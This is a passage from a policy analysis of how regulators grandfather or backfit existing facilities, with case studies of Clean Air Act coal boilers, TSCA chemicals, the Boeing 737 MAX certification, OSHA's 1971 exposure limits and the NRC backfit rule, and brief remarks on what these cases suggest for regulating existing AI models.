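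Heutel also simulated a rule 10% stricter that still applied only to new boilers. Owners replaced fewer old boilers, as the theory of new source bias predicts, yet emissions in 1995 were 10% lower. Owners built fewer new coal boilers but about as many oil and gas boilers as before. New source bias can therefore slow replacement without increasing overall pollution. But the relevant comparison for deciding whether to grandfather is with a rule for all boilers, and compared with that rule the exemption still cost a great deal.

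Old plants were still subject to some regulation. Kizielewicz reports in *New Study Looks at Effects of Clean Air Act on Power Plants* that the Clean Air Acts of 1963 and 1970 helped cause large, lasting declines in output and productivity at fossil-fuel plants opened before 1963. This is compatible with the boiler study, because an old plant may run less than it would without any clean-air law and still run more than it would under New Source Review.

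### Chemicals and aircraft: exemptions that do not wear out

An exemption for an existing chemical has no natural end, unlike one for a boiler, which eventually fails. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling chemicals already on the market without a safety review, and EPA compiled an inventory of about 62,000 of them. Anyone who wanted to make a substance outside the inventory had to notify EPA 90 days in advance, which gave the agency a chance to demand tests or restrict the substance.

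EPA could also restrict an old chemical, but only by proving that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choosing the least burdensome remedy. A federal appeals court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos in 1991 because the agency had not met this standard. In four decades, EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under this power.

New source bias was probably weaker for chemicals than for boilers. The maker of a new chemical had to file a notice but did not have to run a standard set of safety tests first, so the rule added less to the cost of a safer substitute than a scrubber added to the cost of a boiler. The main problem was that nobody had to examine the old substances. Like chemicals, AI models do not wear out and need replacing, so a law that exempts existing models could leave them exempt indefinitely.

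In aviation, the exemption applies to a design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a type of aircraft, and the maker can later seek approval for a changed version. Parts affected by a significant change must generally meet current standards, but unaffected parts can meet older ones. The maker can also obtain exceptions where full compliance would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. Replacing old 737s with the MAX therefore does not end the exemption, because the new aircraft still partly follow older standards.

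Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, faulty data from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The exemption only partly explains the crashes, because Boeing had added the software for the MAX, and both Boeing and the FAA misjudged how quickly pilots would respond to it. However, the MAX was exempt from some current standards for cockpit alerts, which help pilots find the most urgent problem when several warnings sound at once. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also criticised the FAA's process because it considered changes separately and neglected their combined effect on the aircraft and crew.

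### The case for exempting old units

Owners relied on the rules in force when they built their plants, and many people consider it unfair to change those rules afterwards. Adding equipment to an old plant also often costs more than including it in a new one. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) presents these considerations as an economic argument. Someone who has complied with an old rule must pay to adjust to a new one, and society gains only the improvement over what the old rule already achieved. Shavell concludes that laws should change less often than if past compliance did not matter, and that exemptions are sometimes desirable.

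In an invented example, a factory causes $100 of harm a year without a filter. An old type of filter costs $10 a year and prevents $80 of the harm, while a new type costs $20 and prevents $95. A new factory should install the new type, because it prevents $15 more harm for $10 more. A factory that has already paid for the old type would have to spend the full $20 to prevent the same $15 of harm, so it makes sense to exempt that factory.

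The argument is weaker for many of the exempt coal boilers. An owner who had never installed a scrubber had none to write off, and adding one would have removed most of the remaining pollution. The example also assumes that the factory's closing date is fixed, but new source bias changes it. Shavell includes air pollution among the areas where his analysis suggests possible reforms.

Exemptions also help a bill pass. The law professor Richard Revesz, quoted by Harvey (2016), said that an exemption can win over the owners of existing plants, or at least weaken their resistance. Stavins adds that legislators can put most of the cost on unbuilt factories, whose future owners and workers do not lobby.

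Scholars disagree about whether Congress could have done without the exemption. In *Struggling for Air*, Revesz and Jack Lienke call it the tragic flaw of the 1970 law. They point out that Congress set national standards for existing sources of water pollution only two years later. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, replies that a federal permit programme already covered existing water polluters, so the politics were different. The chairmen of the Senate and House committees responsible for the air bill both came from West Virginia, a coal state. Congress also planned for states to make old plants either cut pollution until the local air met national health standards or close. In 1970 scrubbers were unproven, few people knew about acid rain, and experts expected oil and nuclear power to replace much of the coal.

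Oren agrees that the exemption almost certainly kept old plants open, and that the requirement for scrubbers on new ones was the main reason. His defence fits 1970 much better than 1977, when Congress widened the gap between old and new plants even though the oil embargo had made coal attractive again and many states had abandoned their ambitious plans for old plants. According to Oren, the scrubber mandate began in the House as a concession to producers of high-sulphur coal, who feared that new plants would burn cleaner coal instead. He also doubts that a national standard for old plants would have achieved much. In 1972 Congress ordered EPA to set standards for power plants' cooling-water intakes, which kill fish, and EPA did not do so until 2004.

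### How the exemptions ended

Congress provided that an old coal boiler would lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Routine maintenance did not count, but the line between the two was unclear, and EPA enforced the provision weakly for two decades. Bialek and colleagues describe documents from a court case against Duke Energy that show how much an owner could rebuild under the exemption. By the late 1980s, some of Duke's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Duke rebuilt parts of them between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the generating units.

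Stricter enforcement also had drawbacks. In 1999 the government sued seven power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over past modifications. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found some evidence that owners at risk of losing their exemption then cut investment in their plants, though they found no loss of fuel efficiency. Detroit Edison wanted to install turbine blades that would have saved fuel, but EPA ruled that this would end the exemption. The company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output. In 2003 EPA proposed to relax the requirements by treating replacement work costing up to 20% of a plant's value as routine, but an appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

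Later rules that ignored a boiler's age did more to control pollution from old plants. The acid rain programme of 1990 required power plants to hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Congress gave existing plants free allowances based on their past fuel use, and owners kept receiving them even after a plant closed. This compensated owners for their earlier investment without rewarding them for keeping the plant open. Oren describes how rules on mercury and on pollution that crosses state lines then forced further controls, although the whole process took nearly half a century. New Source Review still exempted the old boilers, and Bialek-Gregory and colleagues found that this exemption had strong effects even with the later rules in place.

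Congress tightened the law on existing chemicals in 2016. It dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome remedy and ordered EPA to evaluate these chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at any time and a deadline of about three years for each. EPA counts roughly 40,000 chemicals in active use. At the minimum pace, evaluating all of them would take about 6,000 years, although most will probably never need a full evaluation. In 2024 EPA banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States, 33 years after the court had overturned its earlier ban.

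Congress acted faster on aircraft because of the two crashes. A December 2020 law barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying airliners that lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required additional safety features on the MAX, including aircraft already in service.

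## Limits copied once from an outside standard: OSHA's exposure limits

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits the concentration of about 470 substances in the air of American workplaces. The limits apply to both old and new factories, so no owner has an exemption to protect, yet most of them date from 1971. Because OSHA adopted about 425 limits at once, this is one of the rare cases with a complete list of initial requirements, so we can count how many later changed. As of 2014, 95% of OSHA's limits had not changed since 1971, according to the trade magazine ISHN. OSHA itself describes many of them as "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health".

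### A two-year window

Congress created OSHA through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and wanted it to have rules quickly. Section 6(a) of the Act gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and the agreed standards of recognised private bodies, without a hearing or public comment. The Labor Department already applied about 400 exposure limits to government contractors, taken from the 1968 list of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. ACGIH recommends concentrations that it believes nearly all workers could breathe day after day without harm. OSHA adopted these limits and about 25 more from the American Standards Association, another private body.

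Congress expected the first limits to need improvement. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) quotes a Senate report that conceded the early standards "may not be as effective or up to date as is desirable" and called it essential to keep improving them. The limits rested on research from the 1950s and 1960s, and most addressed the immediate effects of a chemical rather than diseases that develop after years of exposure to lower concentrations.

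OSHA reissued the rule in August 1971 with the numbers printed in tables and no reference to any ACGIH publication. *Senco Products, Inc*, a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA, describes this change. ACGIH continued to review its list every year, but its revisions between 1968 and 2011 did not alter OSHA's tables. It lowered more than 200 values and raised about six in that period, according to FACOSH's *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor*, a report by a federal advisory council.

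### What section 6(b) requires

Since the two years ended, OSHA has had to use section 6(b) of the Act to add, change or repeal a limit, except in emergencies. It must publish a proposal, take comments and hold a public hearing if anyone asks for one. Courts have read the Act as requiring OSHA to find that workers face a significant risk of material harm under the existing limit, and that the new limit would substantially reduce that risk. OSHA must also find that a typical firm could meet the new limit in most of its operations, using technology that exists or that industry could reasonably develop, and that compliance would not threaten an industry's long-term profitability or competitive structure. Some courts expect OSHA to show feasibility separately for every industry that uses the substance. They also examine OSHA's evidence more closely than most other agencies' evidence.

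The requirement to show significant risk comes from a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. OSHA had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm, reasoning that nobody had demonstrated a safe level and that 1 ppm was the lowest level industry could achieve. The leading opinion held that the Act requires safe workplaces but not the removal of every risk. OSHA therefore had to show that workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm, and it had not done so. The decision meant that OSHA had to prove significant risk whenever it wanted to lower a limit, even though it had never had to justify the original one.

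The Court said, as an illustration, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. It added that OSHA need not calculate an exact probability, but OSHA adopted one extra death or serious illness per 1,000 workers, over a 45-year working life, as its usual benchmark. To estimate such a risk, OSHA staff select the best studies, fit a curve relating exposure to disease, and extend it to concentrations below those in the data. They then test how much the result depends on their assumptions.

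The benzene ruling delayed tightening but did not prevent it. OSHA started again in 1983 and issued a new standard in 1987 with the same limit of 1 ppm. A few industry segments remain at 10 ppm. A new limit does not always bring the risk down to the benchmark, because OSHA can require only what is feasible. OSHA estimated that its new limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, would still allow more than 10 cases per 1,000 workers.

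### One rule for 428 substances

By 1988, OSHA had issued standards for only 24 individual substances, and it calculated that reviewing the chemicals then in use would take decades, so it decided to revise its limits together. It selected substances for which ACGIH's latest list had a new or stricter value, and compared these values with recommendations from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. Where the two differed significantly, OSHA reviewed the underlying studies. If the studies showed harm at concentrations the existing limit allowed, OSHA treated the risk as significant and chose a lower limit, in some cases by applying a safety factor to the lowest concentration known to cause harm. It also surveyed 5,700 firms and visited 90 to check whether industry could comply.

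The final rule, published in January 1989, lowered 212 limits and set 164 new ones. OSHA expected it to cost $788 million a year and prevent 683 deaths a year, or about $1.15 million per death prevented, before counting any illnesses. OSHA considered 52 other substances in the rule without lowering their limits, and OSHA (1993) counted a further 168 on its tables that the rule had not covered at all. In 1989, therefore, OSHA judged that about half of its existing limits needed to be lower. The figure of 95% unchanged overstates how many limits were inadequate at that time, though ACGIH has lowered more values since.

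Both industry and labour sued. Industry groups objected that OSHA had combined too many substances in one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, argued that several of the new limits were too weak. Only 23 of the 428 limits were still in dispute when the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the entire rule in July 1992.

The opinion, reproduced in Justia's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, allowed OSHA to regulate many substances in one rule but required evidence for each limit. OSHA had not estimated the risk from each substance or explained how it chose its safety factors. It had assessed costs only for very broad sectors, such as "chemicals and allied products", and the court feared that these averages could hide a small industry that the rule would ruin. This was a reasonable concern, but the remedy put workers back under limits that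 OSHA had adopted without any findings on risk or feasibility. The government did not pursue an appeal, and OSHA returned to the earlier limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. It also abandoned a proposal to extend the stricter limits to construction, shipping and farming. Most of the 212 limits that OSHA tried to lower are still at their earlier levels 37 years after the attempt.

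The court ruling on OSHA's 1989 rule still allowed the agency to revise limits in smaller groups with better evidence, so the usual explanation, that the courts froze the limits, is broadly right only about that rule. OSHA tried this narrower approach in 1995. It identified 60 priority substances, reduced the list to 20 and then to seven, and studied those for several years, but issued no rule. For some of the seven, it found that exposures had already fallen or that firms had voluntarily introduced adequate controls. For others, completing the analysis would have taken too much of its staff and budget. OSHA acknowledges that it has generally taken a conservative approach to satisfying the courts since 1992.

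The agency has had more success setting limits for individual substances, but it has done so for only a few. OSHA counts new limits for 16 agents since 1970, along with standards for 13 carcinogens that do not set a numerical limit. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's audit office, examined 58 major OSHA standards from 1981 to 2010, covering accidents as well as chemicals. They took an average of 93 months to issue, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The quickest was the 1989 rule that the court struck down. Nine standards with a timetable imposed by Congress or a court took an average of 55 months. The Act itself does not require OSHA to review its old limits.

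### Trichloroethylene in numbers

Trichloroethylene is a solvent used to remove grease from metal. OSHA's limit is 100 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. The limit comes from a 1967 American Standards Association standard rather than from ACGIH. The table compares trichloroethylene with four other substances, using figures from OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, which lists the agency's limits beside those of other bodies. The California and NIOSH figures date from 2021.

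| Substance | OSHA limit (ppm) | California limit (ppm) | NIOSH recommendation (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trichloroethylene | 100 | 25 | Listed as a carcinogen, with no figure in the table |
| Toluene | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethylene dichloride | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |

California now proposes to lower its trichloroethylene limit much further. Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026) reports a state board's estimate that a lower limit would cut the lifetime cancer risk from 106 cases per 1,000 workers to one. The higher figure presumably describes exposure at California's present limit. If so, workers exposed at the federal limit, which is four times as high, would face a risk of more than 106 per 1,000, or over a hundred times OSHA's usual benchmark. The risk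 would be 424 per 1,000 if it rose in direct proportion to exposure, but it may not do so at such high levels. Many workplaces will have concentrations well below the legal maximum.

Newer exposure values can differ widely from one another. For toluene, another solvent, OSHA's limit is 200 ppm and NIOSH's is 100 ppm. ACGIH's value was 20 ppm when OSHA launched its comparison tables in 2013, as EHS Today reported, and California's is lower still. An agency that wanted to replace OSHA's limit would have to choose among these three stricter values and defend its choice.

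### Static and dynamic adoption

A government adopts an outside standard statically when it copies the text or names a particular edition. Later revisions then have no legal effect until the government adopts them. Under dynamic adoption, revisions take legal effect automatically. If an outside body lowered its exposure limit for a chemical from 100 ppm to 50 and later to 10, a static rule based on the first version would still allow 100 ppm, while a dynamic rule would allow only 10. Legislators would face the same choice if they required AI developers to follow an outside testing standard.

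OSHA's tables are static. The US Energy Department's rule for its contractors is also static, but its numbers are newer because it names ACGIH's 2005 edition. The State Department uses ACGIH's value whenever it is lower than OSHA's and doesn't name an edition, so its limits follow ACGIH's revisions but can never become weaker than OSHA's.

British Columbia draws on the same private source as OSHA did. Its regulation forbids exposure above ACGIH's values unless the provincial agency, WorkSafeBC, decides otherwise. Although the regulation is designed to follow ACGIH's updates, revisions do not take effect automatically. According to WorkSafeBC's *2026 New or Revised ACGIH Threshold Limit Values and B.C. Exposure Limits* (2026), ACGIH publishes changes twice a year, and WorkSafeBC places each affected substance on a list of exclusions. The existing limit remains in force while a committee reviews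 the health evidence, checks whether validated methods exist for measuring the substance, and consults interested parties. The board of directors then decides whether to adopt the new value. Nitric acid and the insect repellent DEET were among the substances on the June 2026 list. WorkSafeBC's *OHS Policies* (2026) records a similar update in May for ACGIH's December 2025 changes.

The province's system is therefore closer to a review that an outside body triggers every six months. The board can reject a revision, and a long delay would preserve the old limit just as OSHA's tables do. But each revision gives the board a specific number that it has the power to adopt. British Columbia also has different courts and legislation, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the arrangement contributes by itself.

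Fully automatic adoption would meet serious objections. It would delegate lawmaking to a private association that voters cannot remove. Companies would have more reason to lobby the association's committees, and in the United States they could also challenge the delegation as unconstitutional. Some employers might be unable to meet a new value, or even to measure compliance with it, because ACGIH considers only health when it sets values. ACGIH itself opposes turning its values into legal standards without an analysis of costs and available controls. Employers might also lack fair notice, since their legal duties would change when a private committee voted. ACGIH holds the copyright in its values and sells the complete list, so some firms might have to pay to find out what the law required.

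British Columbia's review addresses much of this, but it is slower. Experts whom GAO interviewed suggested another compromise, in which Congress would let OSHA revise a group of outdated health standards together, using industry consensus standards instead of analysing each hazard separately. This would resemble section 6(a). If Congress allowed it only once, the new limits would also gradually become outdated.

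### Partial substitutes and recent proposals

Many large companies follow internal limits stricter than OSHA's. The agency encourages this through its comparison tables, and safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals must list ACGIH's values as well as the legal limits. Federal employers have also gone beyond the legal limits. According to FACOSH, the Army uses whichever of the OSHA and ACGIH limits is stricter, while the Navy gives priority to OSHA's 1989 limits, which the court struck down.

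Exposures can therefore fall while the legal limit stays the same. OSHA found in the 1990s that exposures to carbon disulfide and hydrazine had declined substantially since 1989. Firms had already begun preparing to meet the short-lived rule, which may explain some of that decline. Voluntary limits also give the least help to workers whose employers ignore them.

State law offers stronger protection where it exists. California enforces its own, more extensive list of exposure limits, and OSHA says the state's statutory requirements on risk and feasibility are no less protective than the federal ones. The wording of the federal Act is therefore less likely to be the only reason federal limits have stayed frozen, although a state agency has fewer industries to study and different courts review its rules.

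The main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 concern substances that OSHA had already regulated individually. OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking* lists proposed changes from July 2025 to the respirator requirements for asbestos, acrylonitrile and other substances. OSHA argued that moving such requirements into its general respirator standard would remove duplication without reducing protection, but Jenner & Block's *OSHA Advisory Committee Raises Concerns Over Agency’s Respirator Standard Overhaul* (2026) reports that an advisory committee raised concerns. The proposals would be a rollback if workers ended up with less effective respirators, even if the exposure limits stayed the same. Occupational Health & Safety's *Coalition Urges Single Federal Standard for Chemical Safety* (2026) reports that industry groups are seeking broader changes and have asked OSHA and the Environmental Protection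 Agency to align their workplace chemical rules and eliminate duplicate standards.

Section 6(b) also slows deregulation. OSHA reopened 14 of the rulemaking records in July 2026, a year after it published the respirator proposals, to take comment on recommendations from its construction advisory committee, according to AIHA's *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026).

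## Imposing new requirements on operating nuclear plants

OSHA kept weak limits largely because it found new ones hard to write. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, writes new requirements regularly, but each must pass a further test before the NRC can impose it on a plant that already has a licence. Some American reactors are licensed to run for 80 years, so this test determines how much of what engineers learn after a plant opens is applied to that plant.

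### How the backfit rule developed

The current rule, eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organisation needed to build or run it. The change must result from a new or amended regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an old one, and must come after the NRC has approved the plant. Because new interpretations count, the NRC must justify a backfit even when it tightens a vague rule only by reading it more strictly, as in Hacker's conversion.

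The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the first version of the backfit rule in 1970. The rule let the agency order a backfit that would provide "substantial, additional protection" required for public health and safety, but it gave no method for deciding whether a backfit would do so. GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985) found that the agency had formally invoked the rule only once, in 1973, at Indian Point 1 near New York. The owner closed the reactor rather than pay for the changes.

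In practice, NRC staff obtained changes informally. When a company applied for an operating license or wanted to restart a reactor after refuelling, the staff could ask why the plant lacked a new safety feature. Installing the feature usually cost the company less than waiting for an answer. Of 29 backfits that GAO examined, 22 came from staff guidance and seven from new or revised regulations. The NRC's senior staff officer counted as many as 87 ways of sending new requirements to companies.

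The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found in 1979 that the backfit rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. An NRC task force later complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have reduced safety. In 1985 the NRC kept the requirement that a backfit substantially increase protection and added a requirement that its benefits justify its costs.

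The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allowed the NRC to consider costs when deciding on backfits. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument but still struck down the 1985 rule. The court read the Act as requiring the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost, but allowing it to weigh costs when deciding whether to demand more than that. The rule ignored costs when the NRC enforced its existing standard of adequate protection, but the agency's lawyers told the court that the Commission would consider costs when deciding whether to make that standard stricter. The court held that the Act forbade this.

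Under the NRC's 1988 version of the rule, the agency ignores costs when it enforces, defines or redefines adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the NRC needed objective criteria to separate adequate protection from anything beyond it. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without requiring such criteria.

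### The present test

The first edition of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) described backfitting as an inherent part of regulation that needs formal review. A 2020 draft revision gives staff a sequence of questions. Combining those questions with the text of the rule gives the following procedure.

1. Does the backfit rule cover this action and this plant? Research reactors, for example, fall outside it.
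2. Would the action impose a new or changed requirement or interpretation? A request for information does not, although the NRC must justify the burden of answering it.
3. Does the plant need the change for adequate protection, or is the Commission redefining what counts as adequate? If so, the cost test does not apply. Cost can influence only the choice between ways of reaching the same level of protection.
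4. Does the plant need the change to comply with its licence, an existing rule or its owner's written commitments? The cost test does not apply here either.
5. For any other change, would it substantially increase overall protection, and would that increase justify the direct and indirect costs at this plant? The NRC may impose the change only if the answer to both parts is yes.

If inspectors find that a plant's pipe supports differ from the approved drawings, they can order repairs at step 4. If the supports match the drawings but new research suggests that stronger ones would be better, the NRC has to justify requiring them at step 3 or step 5. Because adequate protection has no numerical definition, a majority of the commissioners can often decide whether step 3 or step 5 applies.

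### What passes the cost test

The NRC values each person-rem of avoided radiation dose at $5,200 in its cost-benefit calculations. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or of 0.01 rem to each of 100 people. The NRC adopted the $5,200 figure in 2022, replacing the $2,000 it had used since 1995. The new figure is roughly $9 million, the value placed on preventing one death, multiplied by 0.058%, the chance of fatal cancer per rem.

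In an invented example, a modification would cut the chance of a large radioactive release at one plant from 10 in a million to 5 in a million per year. Such a release would give the surrounding population a total dose of 5 million person-rem and cause $20 billion of other damage. On average, the modification would avoid 25 person-rem a year, valued at $130,000, and $100,000 a year of other damage. The table shows the present value of this $230,000 yearly benefit.

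| Years the plant will still run | Benefit at a 7% discount rate | Benefit at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.9 million | $1.1 million |
| 20 | $2.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 40 | $3.1 million | $5.3 million |

If the modification cost $2 million, it would pass the test at a plant with 20 years left but fail at one with five. At $4 million, it would pass only with 40 years left and the lower discount rate. At $15 million, it would fail in every case. Even a modification that removed the whole risk would be worth only twice the amounts in the table, so the test could not justify spending more than that on any design.

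A cheap change can also fail because it adds too little protection. Avoiding 0.1 person-rem a year for 20 years would be worth about $5,500 at the 7% discount rate. A change that achieved this for $3,000 would be worth more than it cost, but few people would call the increase in protection substantial.

Expensive protection against accidents that the NRC considers very unlikely therefore tends to fail the test, especially at plants near the end of their lives. If the true chance of a release were ten times the estimate, every figure in the table would be ten times as high. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in its first lawsuit that the 1985 rule encouraged too much reliance on such estimates and left out the money that preventing an accident would save. The court struck down the rule on other grounds without deciding either objection.

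### What the NRC imposed after three accidents

| Accident | Main changes | How the NRC imposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1975 | Better fire prevention, detection and firefighting | Staff guidance and licence amendments, followed by a rule in 1980 |
| Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979 | Emergency centres, reactor-water sampling and better training | Staff guidance, letters and orders, with some requirements later written into rules |
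| Meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011 | Portable pumps and generators, stronger vents and gauges for spent-fuel pools | Orders in 2012 and 2013, followed by a rule in 2019 |

The Browns Ferry fire burned for seven hours and disabled critical safety systems. The NRC already had general fire standards but no document explaining how to meet them. Its staff wrote detailed guidance in 1976 and urged every operating plant to follow it. Many owners agreed, but the staff could not resolve every issue at about 20 plants, so the Commission issued a binding rule in 1980. According to GAO, the rule also set some stricter requirements for owners who had already begun work under the guidance.

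At Three Mile Island, high radiation prevented operators from sampling the reactor's cooling water for several days, so they did not know how badly the fuel was damaged. The NRC then required plants to have equipment that could analyse a sample within an hour. From 2000, it let plants remove this equipment, after concluding that operators could get the information they needed in other ways.

Changes linked to Three Mile Island accounted for about a quarter of backfitting costs at 35 older plants through 1982, or $14.9 million of an average $57.7 million per plant. Routine reviews, new research and smaller incidents led to many more changes than the accident did, although nuclear regulation is usually described as driven by accidents.

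Fukushima was the first of the three accidents to occur under the cost test. In March 2012, the Commission ordered all plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, and plants of certain older designs to install reliable vents that release pressure from the reactor building's containment. It treated both measures as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh their costs. The commissioners disagreed about whether the order on fuel-pool gauges was also necessary for adequate protection, so they exempted it from the backfit rule.

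The cost test mattered more for the next set of proposals. In 2012 NRC staff recommended filters to trap radioactive material leaving the vents. The quantified benefits were lower than the costs, so the staff also relied on benefits they could not express in money. The Commission declined to order filters. In 2013 it required the vents to work during a severe accident, which it considered worth the cost, and in 2015 it ended work on a rule that might have required more.

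The 2019 rule made the main emergency requirements permanent, but the Commission voted three to two to remove several provisions its staff had proposed. The most important provision would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the floods and earthquakes estimated with current methods, which at many sites were more severe than the plant's designers had assumed. The majority also removed requirements for drills and for some training and emergency-response capabilities. It argued that the staff had not justified these provisions as backfits, and that the NRC could deal with the new flood and earthquake estimates plant by plant. The two dissenters considered the new estimates central to the lesson of Fukushima, where the tsunami was far higher than the plant's design allowed for.

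### A barrier to improvement or a check on unexamined changes

The best evidence for the rule comes from before the cost test. GAO found that two companies had installed instruments, at about $100,000 per plant, to address NRC staff concerns about a chemical used to control the nuclear reaction. The NRC later decided that accidents involving the chemical posed no significant risk to the public. A new testing requirement for emergency diesel generators made them less reliable. In 1981 companies told NRC managers they were postponing major maintenance to meet new requirements, and the managers concluded that the pace of change had become a safety problem.

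The cost of such mistakes is harder to establish. The owners of the 35 plants reported spending $2 billion on backfitting through 1982 and expected to spend another $1.2 billion, but nobody had estimated the benefits. GAO looked more closely at seven plants and found that about 35% of the spending dealt with possible failures to comply with existing requirements. GAO did not consider bringing a plant into line with its licence to be backfitting.

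Critics see the present rule as a barrier because the NRC must justify a change. Plant owners can appeal, while the procedures of 1986 gave the public no chance to comment on individual backfits. An optional relaxation needs no backfit analysis because it imposes nothing, so the NRC can loosen a requirement for existing plants more easily than it can tighten one. Since 2019, agency policy has required staff to justify any new conditions they attach when an owner requests a licence change, which restricts one of the informal routes common before 1985. An AI regulator under a similar rule would have to justify asking for more than an accepted safety case provided, even if it had thought the case weak when accepting it.

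Most of GAO's evidence supports analysing a change before imposing it. It gives less support to also requiring that the benefits justify the costs at each plant, since many of the bad backfits would have failed a simple check on whether they improved safety. The critics' case also has a gap, because the Commission imposed its most important Fukushima requirements without a cost test, so the rule did not stop it from acting when a majority wanted to. The rule probably had more effect on changes that staff never proposed because they expected them to be rejected, and there is little record of these.

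### Regimes that reopen the question

Britain requires the operator of a nuclear site to review its safety case periodically, in practice every ten years. The operator compares the plant with modern standards and must make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. It can refuse an improvement as too expensive only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Official guidance has cited ratios of cost to benefit from about 2 to 10, depending on the risk. In the earlier example of a plant with 20 years left, an American owner could refuse a modification costing more than $2.4 million at the 7% rate. With the same estimate of benefits, a British owner might have to spend about $5 million at a ratio of 2, or $24 million at a ratio of 10.

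A 2014 European Union directive requires a safety reassessment at least every ten years and uses the safety objective for new plants as a reference for improving old ones. In 2021 the French regulator set conditions for 32 reactors to continue past 40 years, after a review that compared them with the objectives for newer designs. The United States has no equivalent requirement; the NRC maintains that its continuous oversight serves the same purpose, and its licence renewal reviews concentrate on ageing equipment.

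It is hard to tell how much the periodic reviews themselves achieve. France, Germany and Sweden had fitted filters to reactor vents well before 2011, but mainly because of separate decisions made after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Japan also reviewed its plants every ten years before the Fukushima disaster. In 2008 the Fukushima plant's owner calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, compared with the 5.7 metres it had planned for, but it did not build new defences. Japan's regulators then had no clear legal power to impose new standards on existing reactors.

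Japan gained the power to impose new requirements on existing reactors in 2012, when it amended its reactor law and created a new regulator. New standards took effect in July 2013, and existing reactors had to meet them before they could restart. The regulator gave owners extra time, until 2018, to build backup control facilities for use in a terrorist attack, then changed the deadline to five years after it approved each plant's detailed construction plan. When owners asked for more time in 2019, it refused. Kyushu Electric had to stop its two Sendai reactors in March and May 2020 and could restart them only late that year, after completing the facilities. Kansai Electric stopped its Mihama 3 reactor in October 2021, four months after restarting it, for the same reason.

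These reactors had already passed the main safety review, so the stoppages show that the regulator would enforce a backfit even against a plant that had passed. The regulator also had unusual leverage at the start, because nearly all of Japan's reactors were idle when the new standards took effect and owners needed its approval to earn anything from them. Of the 54 reactors in service before the accident, owners have permanently closed 21, including the ten at the two Fukushima sites. While the reactors were idle, Japan burned more imported gas and coal, which raised costs and pollution.

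### The overhaul since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise all its regulations. The order also requires decisions on reactor licences within 18 months, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

The rules that the NRC has completed mostly concern new licences and its own procedures.

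- A new optional licensing framework, Part 53, became final in March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the NRC removed a proposed duty to keep the public's radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and relied on its existing radiation rules instead.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) took effect on 15 May.
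- Another final rule lets applicants for commercial licences reuse data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, they must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety.
- A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* calls it the most significant change to the agency's hearing procedures since 2004.

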